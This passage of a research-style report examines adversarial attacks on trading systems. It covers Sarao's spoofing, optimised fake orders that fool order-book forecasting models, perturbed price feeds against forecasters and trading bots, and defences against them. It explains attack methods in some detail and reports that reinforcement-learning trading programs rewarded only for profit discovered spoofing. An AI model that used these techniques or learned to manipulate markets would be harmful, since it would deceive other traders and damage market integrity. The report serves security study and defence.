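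Sarao settled the case in November 2016. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) records a penalty of about $25.7 million, the surrender of about $12.9 million in profits and a permanent trading ban. He also pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. Because he settled, no trial tested his alleged role in the crash. The evidence supports the view that he helped weaken the market that afternoon, but it does not show that the crash would have been avoided without him.

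### The ban on spoofing and the problem of intent

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US financial reform after the 2008 crisis, explicitly banned spoofing in futures markets. It defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The ban came into force in July 2011, too late to cover the Flash Crash, so prosecutors charged Sarao's trading that day as fraud and price manipulation. Their only spoofing count concerned his trading on 10 March 2014.

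Proving a completed manipulation requires showing that the trader made the price artificial, while proving spoofing requires showing only the intent to cancel. An order can therefore be illegal even if nobody reacts to it. However, cancellation alone is weak evidence of that intent. Other traders also cancelled almost half of their large E-mini orders without a trade, and they may have had good reasons, such as new information or a trade elsewhere.

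Sarao left plenty of evidence of intent. He wrote in an e-mail to a programmer that he wanted to "spoof" the market down, and the "cancel if close" function had little purpose except to avoid trades. He also gave accounts of his trading that the records of his software and orders contradicted. He told a European exchange that he entered and deleted every order by hand and that all of them were fully at risk. He told Britain's FCA that his moving orders were a way to catch brief jumps in price and that he rarely used them.

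A program that learns by trial and error might leave no such e-mails. If a firm rewards the program only for profit, it could discover that placing large sell orders and cancelling them before they execute lets it buy at lower prices. It could learn this in the live market or in a simulation whose traders respond to its orders, but not from an ordinary backtest.

A court would then have to find the intent in a person, probably a developer or manager who knew what the program was doing. Useful evidence would include test results, the design of the reward and the firm's response to surveillance alerts. If staff saw that the program cancelled 99% of its large orders and left it running, they would find it hard to claim ignorance. Carelessness alone might not be enough, since CFTC guidance from 2013 requires more than recklessness for spoofing. The agency's separate rule against manipulative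 devices, however, covers reckless conduct.

Investigators could also run the program in a simulation where other traders cannot see its large orders. A genuine order would usually still be worth placing because its purpose is to trade. If the program stopped placing the orders once they were hidden, their value had probably come from their effect on other traders. The test would show what the orders were for, but not whether anyone at the firm knew.

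European law depends less on intent. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, in force since 2016, placing, changing or cancelling an order can be manipulation if it gives or is likely to give a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. The regulation explicitly covers algorithmic strategies. Traders can defend an order by showing that they had a legitimate reason for it and followed accepted market practice. Regulators could therefore act against a firm whose program had learned to spoof, even if they could not prove that anyone had planned it. The EU's separate criminal rules on market abuse, however, are aimed at intentional conduct.

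## Adversarial orders placed in a Nasdaq order book

Goldblum and colleagues used an optimisation algorithm to choose fake orders, while Navinder Sarao had learned from experience where to place his. They tested the orders on models that forecast share prices from Nasdaq's order book. The tests used recorded data, so no fake order reached the exchange. The attacker needs only a trading account and enough money to back the orders, whereas the attackers that Nehemya and colleagues studied have to alter the data feed.

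### The price measure and the models

The data cover Ford, General Electric and Nvidia in September and October 2019. For each stock, the researchers used the first hour of each of 20 trading days, training their models on the first 16 days and testing them on the last four. Each snapshot of the order book lists the ten best buy prices and the ten best sell prices, with the number of shares waiting at each.

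The models receive only the size-weighted average (SWA) of each snapshot:

SWA = sum of (price × shares) ÷ total shares

If the book holds buy orders for 1,000 shares at $9.99 and sell orders for 1,000 shares at $10.01, the SWA is $10.00. Adding buy orders for another 200 shares at $9.99 lowers it to (1,200 × 9.99 + 1,000 × 10.01) ÷ 2,200, or about $9.9991, even though the queue imbalance rises from zero to 0.09, which normally suggests that the price will go up.

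Adding q shares at price p to a book of S shares with average price A changes the average by q × (p − A) ÷ (S + q). An order five cents from the average therefore moves it five times as far as an order of the same size one cent away.

The models predict whether the SWA will rise, fall or stay roughly level over the next ten seconds. Goldblum and colleagues trained three types: a linear model; a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain neural network, with four hidden layers; and an LSTM, which reads a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps.

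### How the algorithm chooses orders

In the first attack, the attacker knows the model, the whole minute of data and the correct forecast. The attacker may add whole shares at any of the 20 listed prices, but must have enough capital to pay for all the orders if they execute. The algorithm looks for orders a that

maximise L(f(SWA(x + δ(a))), y), subject to C(a) ≤ $100,000

Here x is the recorded order book, δ(a) is the change the orders make to it, f is the model, y is the correct answer, L measures the model's error, and C is the capital required.

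The change δ(a) is larger than the orders themselves because the simulation carries each order forward into later snapshots. The simulation is also differentiable, so the algorithm can calculate how adding one share at any moment would affect the model's error at the end of the minute.

This calculation is hard to do quickly. The data list prices by rank (best, second best and so on), but an order stays at a fixed dollar price, and its rank changes whenever the best price moves. The researchers therefore stored the data both ways and had the program translate between the two at every step. The algorithm takes up to 200 steps in the direction that increases the error, and stops when the forecast becomes wrong or the orders exceed the budget.

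### Results with full knowledge

| Stock | Model | Accuracy | Change with random orders | Change with chosen orders | Average capital, successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Linear | 34.66% | −0.27 points | −18.00 points | $26,808 |
| Ford | MLP | 36.56% | −3.44 | −29.34 | $24,055 |
| Ford | LSTM | 36.40% | −0.86 | −14.64 | $10,340 |
| General Electric | Linear | 36.41% | −1.38 | −16.88 | $34,513 |
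| General Electric | MLP | 36.87% | −3.22 | −27.00 | $23,853 |
| General Electric | LSTM | 35.65% | −2.64 | −15.06 | $12,580 |
| Nvidia | Linear | 34.15% | +3.32 | −5.17 | $53,805 |
| Nvidia | MLP | 35.69% | −1.30 | −8.09 | $49,556 |
| Nvidia | LSTM | 37.11% | −1.23 | −1.55 | $5,327 |

The attack cut the Ford MLP's accuracy to about 7%, turning four out of five of its correct forecasts into wrong ones. The orders made up 0.4% of the shares in the book on average. They cost the attacker less than $1 on average, before fees, because few of them executed and the price rose about as often as it fell.

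The random orders required more than $2 million of capital but lowered the same model's score by only 3.44 points. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the models are robust to noise but not to cleverly placed orders. The claim about noise is doubtful for the MLPs. The Ford MLP had scored only 3.2 points better than guessing, so the random orders eliminated its whole advantage. Guessing still scores about 33%, and random orders cannot push a model much below that. The chosen orders did because the attacker knew the right answer and steered the model away from it.

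The models for Nvidia stock were much harder to fool. Nvidia shares cost about $180, compared with $9 for Ford, so $100,000 could back orders for about 550 Nvidia shares or 11,000 Ford shares. Nvidia also had about a fifth of the trading volume. With so few shares to place, the attacker could change the average only in coarse steps.

The LSTMs also lost less accuracy than the MLPs, but Goldblum and colleagues suspected that this was due to gradient masking, in which a model's gradient is of little use to an attacker even though the model remains vulnerable. If so, orders designed with another model's gradient should work better against the LSTMs than orders designed with their own.

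### Orders prepared in advance

Goldblum and colleagues call an attack with full knowledge entirely unrealistic and built a second one without it. The second attack uses a universal perturbation in the form of a schedule of orders. The schedule specifies ranks and times rather than dollar prices (for example, 500 shares at the third-best sell price after 20 seconds), so the attacker can use it on any day. The algorithm chooses the schedule to

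minimise the sum, over past minutes, of L(f(SWA(x + δ(a))), target) + γ × T(δ)

The target is the forecast the attacker wants, T penalises orders that are large relative to the book, and γ sets the weight of that penalty. In one comparison, an unpenalised schedule made up 3.8% of the book and fooled a model on 157 of 341 eligible inputs, while a penalised schedule made up 0.9% and fooled it on 123.

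On Ford data, a schedule computed on the MLP fooled the LSTM on 40.46% of eligible inputs, at 0.8% of the book's size. Eligible inputs are those the model had classified correctly and whose right answer was not already the target. The same schedule fooled the MLP itself on 36.10% and the linear model on 11.90%. The LSTM had resisted direct attacks best but was the easiest to fool with orders built on another model, which supports the suspicion of gradient masking. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of trustworthy AI in finance, still cites this result.

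The 40.46% figure makes the attack sound more powerful than it was, because it covers only inputs that the LSTM forecast correctly and that lay outside the target class. The LSTM was right about 36% of the time, and probably about two-thirds of those cases lay outside the target class, so about a quarter of all inputs were eligible. The attack therefore changed a correct forecast to the target in roughly one minute out of ten. Goldblum and colleagues also give no figure for random orders in this test. If a disturbance scrambled the forecasts, a third of them would land on the target by chance. Random orders this small would probably not scramble them, but only a control test could show how much of the effect came from the attack's design.

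### The resemblance to spoofing

The algorithm had no examples of market manipulation to copy, yet when attacking individual minutes it placed orders mostly at the edges of the visible book, as spoofers do. Sarao placed his orders far from the current price so that nobody would fill them. The algorithm benefits from distance for only partly the same reason, because a distant order stays in the simulated book for longer and also moves the SWA further per share.

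The universal schedules are easier to interpret. To make a model predict a fall, the attacker places sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders, which raises the SWA, lowers it and raises it again. Goldblum and colleagues describe this both as false downward momentum and as turning points that lead the model to predict a return to the average. The second explanation fits the arithmetic better, since the SWA has just risen when the model predicts a fall.

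The simulated attacker never cancels an order, although US law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel. A real attacker would have good reason to cancel, since any order that executes leaves the attacker with an unwanted position.

Programs can also learn to spoof by pursuing profit. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes an experiment in which a simulated trader that could place and cancel limit orders, and was rewarded only for profit, discovered spoofing. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) is weaker evidence of this because its market model already includes the mechanism by which trading manipulates the price.

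### Doubts about realism

The models were weak, and Goldblum and colleagues chose them as a simple test bed, not to match the systems that trading firms use. Each model reduced the whole order book to the SWA, which can change without a trade and is not a price at which anyone can buy or sell. A firm's model would probably use more of the data, which would change its weaknesses but might not remove them.

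The simulation also treats an order as completely filled after any trade at its price, but on a real exchange a new order waits behind earlier ones. The simulated orders therefore probably leave the book too soon, which would make the attack look less effective than it is.

No backtest captures how other traders would react. This limitation is more serious here because a deceived victim's own order would also change the book.

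Even a simulator whose traders react to orders may have flaws that an attacker can exploit. *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (2023) describes a program that learned to generate realistic orders and priced each new sell order relative to the best ask. An agent could offer shares at $99 when the best ask was $101, and the generated sell orders would then follow the price down. If the agent also sold short, it could profit from the fall it had caused. This strategy worked because of the simulator's pricing rule, and real sellers might have bought the cheap shares instead.

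Goldblum and colleagues also did not show that the attack makes money. They tested only its effect on the forecast, not whether the victim's trades would move the price far enough to cover the attacker's fees.

### A simulated market that reacts

Miot (2021), in *Adversarial trading*, measured profits directly in an artificial market with 40 investors and one market maker, a trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell. Each investor had a fixed view and either only bought or only sold.

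Miot's attacker did not know the market maker's rule. It trained a substitute model on the 20 best prices and quantities on each side of the book, then used the fast gradient sign method to find harmful changes to these inputs. The attacker could not make some of these changes, such as reducing the size of another trader's order. It ignored changes to prices and replaced each reduction in quantity with an order on the opposite side. Each of its orders was for one lot, while about 19 lots were waiting at each best price.

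Over a million rounds of trading, the market maker's mean profit fell to 67% of its level without an attacker. Random one-lot orders reduced it to 71%, so the attack's careful design added little. The attacker lost about 50,000 on average, compared with the 177,000 the market maker had earned before the attack. The investors' average loss halved from 4,000 to 2,000.

The market maker was unusually easy to manipulate because it compared the total quantities on the two sides of the book and shifted its quotes by 10% towards the heavier side, however small the difference. In an evenly balanced book, a single lot could therefore determine which way the quotes moved. Miot showed that small orders can hurt a trader who follows such a rule, but not that an attacker would profit from placing them.

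### One-share orders and the arrangement of the data

A different weakness comes from the way many models represent the order book, as a list of the best price and its quantity, then the second best, and so on. If the two best sell prices are $10.02 and $10.04, someone can offer a single share at $10.03. That share becomes the second entry, every later entry moves down one place, and the last one drops off the list. The model then receives very different numbers, although the market has hardly changed.

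Wu, Mahfouz and colleagues tested this effect on five Helsinki stocks in *How Robust are Limit Order Book Representations under Data Perturbation?* (2021). They filled the empty price levels behind the best prices with orders of the minimum size, which left the mid-price unchanged. The accuracy of DeepLOB, a neural network designed for order books, fell from 77.2% to 47.5%. The group's fuller paper, *Towards Robust Representations of Limit Orders Books for Deep Learning Models* (2021), averaged five training runs and found that accuracy fell from 77.30% to 51.35%. These accuracies cannot be compared with those for Nasdaq because the stocks and the forecasting task were different.

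The disturbed network labelled almost every case "stationary". This was correct for 47% of the test cases, which explains why its accuracy did not fall further. In this test, the orders would therefore more often have stopped a trading system from trading than made it trade in the wrong direction. That could still harm the system's owner, but an attacker would find it hard to exploit.

Wu and colleagues fixed the problem by giving every possible price near the mid-price its own entry, with a zero where no orders were waiting. One extra share then changes one entry by one. They also tried a version with running totals of the shares from the mid-price outwards. With the usual ranked list, the small orders cut an LSTM's accuracy from 70.74% to 57.79%. Running totals improved its accuracy without the orders to 77.46%, and it was 77.47% with them.

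This is good evidence that the new format resists one-share orders, but not that it resists attacks in general. The researchers designed the disturbance to disrupt ranked lists and did not look for one that would disrupt the new format. Larger orders would still change the entries, and in the running totals, an order at one price also changes the figure for every price beyond it.

The result also weakens any conclusion that expensive stocks are safe. Goldblum and colleagues let their attacker add shares only at prices already in the book, so they did not test orders at empty price levels. Empty levels are more common where the one-cent price step is small relative to the share price, so the models for Nvidia might have been more exposed to such orders than the models for Ford.

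### Newer models and defences

Goldblum's models are several years old, and newer ones use more detailed data. In *Repurposing Deep Limit Order Book Forecasting for Scenario-Conditioned Market Impact Modeling*, Linna, Baltakys and colleagues (2026) used a Transformer, the type of network behind large language models. It reads the last 512 messages (new orders, cancellations and trades) and forecasts the average mid-price over the next 100. The researchers added artificial messages to about 496,000 real message sequences from February 2026 for seven Nasdaq stocks and compared the forecasts before and after.

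The study measured the change in the probability of a price rise minus the probability of a fall. Trades moved this difference by up to about 0.13. Orders that stayed in the book moved it in the opposite direction from trades on the same side, and larger orders generally had more effect. An order followed by its deletion had a much smaller effect, which was close to zero at the second-best price.

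This result does not show that the model would resist spoofing. The forecast came after the deletion, but a spoofer profits while the false order is still visible. Linna and colleagues also averaged the effects of ordinary messages and did not search for the most harmful ones.

The study shows why a complete defence is difficult. New orders contain useful information, so a model that ignored them to avoid deception would make worse forecasts. Among the groups of real events with a clear effect, the model's average forecast agreed with the market's later direction 97.2% of the time.

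Surveillance systems can look for suspicious orders without changing the forecasting model. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained a neural network to estimate how an order on the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase would affect the price over the next second. Their program then calculates whether a spoofer could expect to profit from the order, weighing the better chance of a good price on a small genuine order against the risk that the large false order executes. The check takes less than a tenth of a millisecond.

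They applied it to four days of trading in December 2024 and flagged 31% of orders worth at least $4,500. None of these flagged orders were at the best price. They were not necessarily manipulative, because the data do not identify traders and an honest order can have the same effect on prices. With so many flags, the method is more useful as a first filter than as an alarm. The $4,500 threshold would also miss the tiny orders that disrupted DeepLOB.

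Other researchers try to make the trading model itself more robust. *StochLOB* (2026) adds large random shocks to a forecasting model's training data, but acknowledges that real shocks have a direction and affect several price levels together. The same is true of an attacker's orders. Random noise had also given Goodfellow's image models little protection. *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (2026) trains a market maker against an adversary that makes trading conditions worse. The market maker learns to limit its losses, which could help whatever causes them, but the adversary represents a hostile market rather than a trader placing deceptive orders.

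*TradeGauntlet* (2026) tests compliance controls, including caps on how far displayed orders can move prices. Its adversaries search for harmful ways to split their orders, which makes it a harder test than a fixed disturbance. Its simplified order book does not reproduce the usual statistical patterns of real markets, so the paper also replays real price histories.

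## Altered price data fed to forecasting models and trading bots

An attacker who controls a trading system's data feed can change any number in it, whereas Goldblum and colleagues only let their attacker add orders to the order book. Experiments fairly consistently show that small edits can change a model's forecast, but it is much less clear that an attacker with this access would gain by keeping the edits small.

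### Attacks on time-series models

A time series is an ordered list of measurements, such as a share's daily closing prices. Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, adapted two image attacks to time series and tested them on 85 public datasets, including engine noise and household electricity use. They trained a neural network to sort each series into categories, then slightly changed the series they tested it on. The fast gradient sign method cut the network's accuracy by 43.2% on average, and a version that takes many small steps cut it by 56.89%. In one example, the network classified altered measurements of cheap Robusta coffee beans as the more valuable Arabica.

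The altered series also cut the accuracy of a second type of network by 38.2% and 42.8%, but both networks had learned from the same data. Short series were harder to attack. For electricity records with only 24 values, the changes had to be at least three times the standard size. This fits Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that the possible damage grows with the number of inputs.

Many trading models forecast a number instead of choosing a category. In *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020) attacked a model that reads 241 daily prices and predicts the mean and spread of a distribution for the next day's price. The model draws a random price from that distribution, adds it to the input and repeats until it has a ten-day path. Its forecast is the average of many such paths.

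The random draws make the gradient hard to calculate, because the attacker needs to know how changing an old price would affect an average of random results. Dang-Nhu and colleagues solved this by writing each drawn price as

price = mean + spread × random number

and holding the random numbers fixed. The mean and the spread depend smoothly on the input prices, so the attacker can calculate a gradient for each path and average the results. The researchers measured the size of an attack as

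size = √(sum of (change ÷ price)²)

A size of 0.016 allows a change of 1.6% to one price, 0.16% to 100 prices, or about 0.10% to all 241.

The attack was tested on a strategy that bought the ten S&P 500 shares with the highest predicted returns and sold short the ten with the lowest. On data from 1993 to 2000, the strategy gained about 0.96% over ten days without interference. An attack of size 0.016 turned this gain into a loss.

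However, the attack in the trading test used information that no real attacker has. Its target for each share was the reverse of the share's true return over the next ten days, measured from the average. Anyone who knew those returns could profit by trading on them directly. The method itself does not need them. In another test, the researchers pushed individual forecasts towards "buy" or "sell" without using each share's future return, and *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) describes a general form of the attack that needs only a target far from the model's own forecast.

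The attacker could also alter the whole price history. A trader normally has most of the last 241 closing prices on file and can check them against public records, so a real intruder could safely change only the newest ones.

### Newer forecasting models

Time-series foundation models are large forecasting models trained on data from many fields, so users can apply them to a new series without further training. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked six of them on eight datasets covering subjects such as electricity, weather and sales, but not share prices.

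Their attacker does not need to know the future. It takes the model's own forecast, transforms it into the desired one, and searches for input changes that produce the result. The target for each future step is

target = a × forecast + c

A negative value of *a* flips the forecast, turning a predicted rise into a fall, while a value of *c* that grows over time adds a gradual drift. Changing the overall shape or level of a forecast was easier than changing a few steps within it, which suits an attacker who wants a trading system to predict the wrong direction.

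The models differed greatly in their vulnerability. The gradient-based attack, which had full knowledge of the model, raised TimesFM's forecasting error by 15 to 49 times the original error, depending on the dataset. An attacker who could only submit inputs and observe forecasts raised it by one to four times. The same query-based attack raised UniTS's error by at most 23%. TimeMoE resisted the gradient-based attack fairly well but did worse against the query-based one on all eight datasets, which suggests that its gradient masked the weakness, as Goldblum and colleagues suspected of their LSTMs.

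The results are averages that include large changes, although Zhang and colleagues call some of the changes subtle. The attacker could alter between a quarter and all of the inputs, each by 0.25 to 1 times the variance of the series. The figures for TimesFM are therefore weak evidence about the effect of edits small enough to pass a trading firm's filters.

The models were most sensitive to the newest inputs, which are also the easiest for an attacker on a live feed to change. Longer input histories improved accuracy on unaltered data but made attacks more damaging. When the attacker could alter half the inputs, extending the history from 128 to 512 values increased the error more than sevenfold.

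Language models can also forecast time series. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) describes an attack on these models that uses neither gradients nor future values. The attacker tries to turn the forecast into a random walk, a path in which each step is random. This would spoil a trader's forecasts, but the attacker could not tell from it which way the trader was about to trade.

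The most important change since 2020 may be that attackers can know more about the model they target. Zhang and colleagues attacked the versions that developers had officially released. If a trader uses a released model unchanged, an attacker can obtain the same model and prepare a white-box attack on it, which is not possible with a firm's private model.

### One perturbation for every 25 minutes

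Nehemya and colleagues designed one universal perturbation for their victim's 25 one-minute records, to make it predict "increase" whatever prices arrive.

The perturbation has to change the shape of the price path. Raising all 25 prices by the same percentage would have almost no effect, because the system converts average prices into rates of change. To find a suitable shape, the researchers adapted the search method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues so that it targets a single prediction, "increase", and checks past samples in batches instead of one at a time.

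The researchers built the perturbations from 120 samples taken between 2 and 4 January 2018. They then tested the perturbations on data from the following six weeks, using three neural networks with different designs, all trained on earlier data. For each stock, each week's test set contained 100 samples in which the price rose and 100 in which it fell.

In the main test, on five large US stocks, the models predicted "increase" for more than 92% of the altered samples on average. Random changes of the same size shifted the rate by no more than 2 percentage points. A second test compared stocks at different prices:

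| Average stock price | Average change | Accuracy on true data | "Increase" after the attack | Predictions the attack changed | Predictions random noise changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,100 | $0.266 | 66.65% | 91.35% | 41.41% | 15.64% |
| $545 | $0.152 | 68.01% | 89.55% | 39.58% | 15.96% |
| $141 | $0.036 | 67.26% | 93.93% | 43.93% | 18.08% |

The 92% should be compared with a baseline of about 50%. Half the samples were true increases, so a model with equal accuracy in both directions would predict "increase" about half the time without any attack. The table supports this estimate. For the cheapest stocks, the attack changed 43.93% of predictions and left 93.93% at "increase", so the models must have predicted "increase" for at least 50% of the unaltered samples. A rise from about 50% to 92% means the attack reversed roughly five out of six "decrease" predictions.

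That is still a large effect. A model that predicts "increase" 92% of the time on a balanced test can be right at most 58% of the time, compared with about 67% before the attack. The attacker also knows in advance which direction the model will probably predict.

Random noise changed about one in six of the models' predictions in the study by Nehemya and colleagues. They conclude that noise does not affect the predictions, but the overall rate stayed level because changes in the two directions cancelled out. The models were therefore fragile even without an attacker, and ordinary data errors of this size could change many of their decisions.

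The perturbation, 0.02% of the price, is also larger than it seems. If a stock typically moves 1% over a 390-minute trading day, and its minute-to-minute moves are independent, it moves about 1% ÷ √390, or 0.05%, in a typical minute. The attacker's change is about two-fifths of that. It could pass for normal movement, but it is a sizeable part of the signal the model uses.

The effect generally faded over the six weeks as prices moved further from those used to build the perturbation. It was weakest in the week of 2 to 8 February 2018, when share prices fell sharply. An attacker would probably need to prepare new perturbations regularly, and could not rely on them during a crash.

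### Transfer and live use

The attack did almost as well without knowledge of the target's design. Perturbations built on one of the three networks made the others predict "increase" for 94% to 95% of IBM samples and 93% to 95% of Apple samples. This transfer test was easier than it appears because all three models shared their training data and preprocessing code. Nehemya and colleagues think the shared code probably explains the result. Hiding a network's design is therefore weak protection if the rest of the system is public, a realistic situation for amateurs who use the same open-source program. A firm with different inputs and its own preprocessing might be much harder to fool.

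The fastest trading systems are therefore probably not the most exposed. Nehemya and colleagues describe their target as high-frequency trading, but a model that uses one-minute records from an online broker to predict five minutes ahead is more like a retail trading bot. The Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, reported in 2023 that several firms it supervises used machine learning on a large scale, mainly to predict prices from the order book. To deceive such a firm, an attacker would have to alter a much more detailed feed consistently and very quickly.

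Live use would raise another problem. The researchers tested separate 25-minute samples, but a system that makes a new prediction every minute reads overlapping ones, so the record for 10:30 is the last of the 25 in one prediction and the second-last in the next. The perturbation has a fixed change for each position, but the attacker can send each record only once. The whole pattern would therefore line up with the model's input only once every 25 minutes, unless the system downloaded all 25 records again for every prediction. An attacker could look for a pattern that works at any alignment, but it might need larger changes or succeed less often.

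### What the attack adds for someone who controls the feed

Someone who can alter the price data a trader receives already has simpler ways to cause harm. They could fake a price crash, delay the data or cut it off. A dishonest broker sees customers' orders and could trade ahead of them, and someone who breaks into customer accounts can trade from them directly, as some hackers have done. A small perturbation is useful to an attacker only if it achieves something these methods do not.

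The main advantage of altering prices by only a few cents is that the attacker could keep influencing predictions for weeks, because changes that small look like data errors. A false crash might trigger a filter or a telephone call, and the customer might change brokers.

Random noise is a weak baseline for judging how much the attack depends on machine learning. A better one would be a simple hand-made pattern of the same size, such as a steady rise in the last few prices, but Nehemya and colleagues did not report such a test. If that pattern also made the models predict "increase" most of the time, a dishonest broker would gain little from the optimisation.

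They also measured predictions, not trades or profits. One retail bot is unlikely to move Apple's share price enough for an attacker to profit. The broker could profit more directly by selling to the deceived customer at a poor price, but the customer's trading records would contain evidence of the fraud.

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2025), in *The Ephemeral Threat*, tested how altered price data affected a trading system's returns. Their simulated system used an LSTM to predict the next day's prices for 38 stocks and gained 25% over two years. The attacker, who had no access to the model, slightly changed one stock's price on one day. According to Apruzzese and Rizvani (2026), in *SAMLAF*, this change could barely affect the forecast and still alter one trade. That trade changed the money and shares available for later decisions, so the portfolio gradually diverged from what it would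 have been without the attack.

More than 60% of the changes tested lowered the system's final return, while the rest left it the same or raised it. This is weak evidence of an effective attack, because about half of the changes would be harmful if altering a trade had a random effect on everything that followed. The tests also share one two-year price history, so they are not independent. The experiment shows that a tiny data error can have lasting consequences for a portfolio, but that an attacker has little control over those consequences.

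Its wider criticism of the field is stronger. The group reviewed more than 7,000 papers from leading venues and another 390 from a broader search, and found only five that addressed security problems specific to machine learning in trading systems. Apruzzese and Rizvani object that such work often assumes unrealistic attackers and measures the model's error but not the effect on the trader's returns.

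### Trading bots that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward in each situation. A trading bot built this way chooses directly between buying, selling and waiting, so an altered price can change its action without first changing a separate forecast.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Algorithmic Trading Policies*, Faghan, Piazza and colleagues (2020) attacked two trading bots with full knowledge of their neural networks, altering only the newest price record each time. The simpler bot traded a single Russian share using the last ten one-minute price records. The other managed a portfolio of $10,000 and ten bitcoin, choosing among 181 actions that combined order sizes with rules for taking profits and limiting losses. It used TensorTrade, an open-source framework that, according to the researchers, people also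 use for live trading.

| Bot | Attacker's aim | Fast gradient sign method | Slower optimisation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Any different action | 21,001 of 31,779 attempts succeeded (66%) | 13,063 of 31,779 (41%) |
| Simple | The action the bot rated worst | 15,779 of 31,779 (50%) | 1,000 of 31,779 (3%) |
| TensorTrade | A different type of action | 6 of 242 (2%) | 6 of 246 (2%) |

These counts come from the tests in which the attacker tried to alter every decision. The simple bot was easy to disrupt, but the attacks almost never made TensorTrade's bot switch between buying, selling and waiting. Another 805 attempts to make it choose one exact action all failed, although some produced the right type of order. Faghan and colleagues still conclude that the attacks harmed its net worth. Their plots show a loss of roughly $2,000 in the worst case, on a portfolio worth about $80,000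 at early 2020 prices. That figure comes from a single run of about 250 hourly steps, so it could easily depend on a few lucky or unlucky trades.

A much simpler attack delayed the newest record by one step, so the bot received true prices that were out of date. The delay lowered the bots' total reward in the tests and required no knowledge of the model. It is therefore a strong alternative to adversarial perturbations for an attacker who only wants a bot to trade badly. However, it gives less control over the direction of the trades, and checking each record's timestamp would often reveal it.

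Faghan and colleagues cite a 2018 security review in which 64% of the trading applications examined used unencrypted connections for logins or trading data. This made it plausible at the time that an attacker could intercept retail customers' data, but the review is old and does not cover the private connections of professional firms.

*Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents* (2023) calls white-box methods obsolete for trading because the models sit behind secure exchange interfaces. A broker, however, knows what data it sent and which orders came back, so with enough examples it could imitate a customer's bot and mount a transfer attack. There may be few professional bots that use reinforcement learning. The AFM did not encounter it at the firms it studied, but warned that its observations could soon be out of date.

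In energy trading, altered data could do physical harm. *Threat analysis of a reinforcement learning trading algorithm* (Patel, 2021) describes a study by the security company F-Secure of FLEXIMAREX, a prototype market in which households and companies trade promises to change their electricity use. Their bots would read market data, along with reports from a local controller that tracks energy production, use and storage.

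An attacker who altered one household's controller could stop its bot from selling energy, leave the batteries full, and demand a ransom. Deceiving many bots at once could cause a surge in demand and, in the worst case, a regional power failure if the grid's own protections also failed. To deceive that many, attacking the market's shared data would be more practical than breaking into each home, but harder if the market is well protected. Because the bots keep learning after installation, false data could also distort their future behaviour. F-Secure analysed these threats but did not test any of them.

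### Defences

Encryption and identity checks on the connection between a broker and its customer would stop most intruders from altering price data in transit. They would not help if the broker were dishonest or under an intruder's control, because the false data would arrive over the same secured connection.

Nehemya and colleagues trained two detectors to find the altered prices, and gave the defender an unrealistic advantage by training them on the exact perturbation that the attacker would use. A detector that compared each sample with similar past samples still failed to find the attacks. A neural network found more of them but raised many false alarms, and both detectors got worse over time. In these tests, 10% of the samples were altered. If attacks are rarer in practice, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

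They also tried adversarial retraining, which means retraining the model on altered samples labeled with the correct answers. When these samples made up 40% of the retraining data, the rate of "increase" predictions under attack fell from over 90% to about 70%. Accuracy on true data fell from almost 70% to slightly below 60%. The normal rate of "increase" predictions and the accuracy of guessing are both about 50%, so retraining removed about half of the attack's effect and about half of the model's advantage over guessing. A trader using the retrained model would lose that accuracy every day, even if no attack ever came.

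Nehemya and colleagues therefore consider retraining unsuitable for trading. Their result supports that conclusion for the models they tested, but they retrained with one fixed perturbation. Stronger methods generate new attacks as the model changes, which might protect it better or reduce its accuracy even further. Goodfellow's digit classifier gained far more from adversarial training, perhaps because the shape of a digit is a much stronger signal than a few minutes of prices.

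Comparing data from several brokers is a more promising defence because it does not depend on recognising an attack. Nehemya and colleagues note that extra feeds cost money, and that unaltered feeds can disagree because of technical faults or small timing differences. For a $141 stock, a filter would have to detect a discrepancy of about four cents without rejecting too much good data. A trader with three feeds could use the middle price each minute instead of setting a threshold, and one altered feed could then never move the price outside the range of the other two. This would add some delay, which matters much less to a bot that trades every few minutes than to a high-frequency firm.

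With even less effort, a customer or regulator could check the data afterwards by subtracting the exchange's official prices from those the broker sent. Accidental errors should vary from day to day, whereas a universal perturbation would leave the same pattern each time. This check would come too late to prevent the first losses, but it would make a long-running attack, where small changes are most useful, much riskier for the broker.

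## The false Associated Press tweet of 2013 and later false reports

An attacker who cannot break into a trader's data feed may still publish something that the trader or its software will read. On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, to falsely report explosions at the White House, and US share prices fell by almost 1% in about two minutes. People in the market blamed automated trading, according to Fox Business' *Speed traders eyed after Twitter hack attack*. The tweet clearly moved prices, but there is only weak evidence that trading programs read it.

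### Five minutes in April 2013

MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013) reports that someone sent phishing messages, which try to trick people into revealing passwords, to AP's corporate network before the break-in. A group called the Syrian Electronic Army later claimed responsibility. Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message* reports that the false tweet went to nearly two million followers.

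Baldauf and Mollner (2016), in *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck*, give the times of the tweets to the second. Wang, Kisling and Lam (2013), in *Fake Tweet Erasing $136 Billion Shows Markets Need Humans*, followed the S&P 500 index by the minute. Together they give this timeline:

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:07 p.m. | The S&P 500 stands at about 1,578, up 1% on the day |
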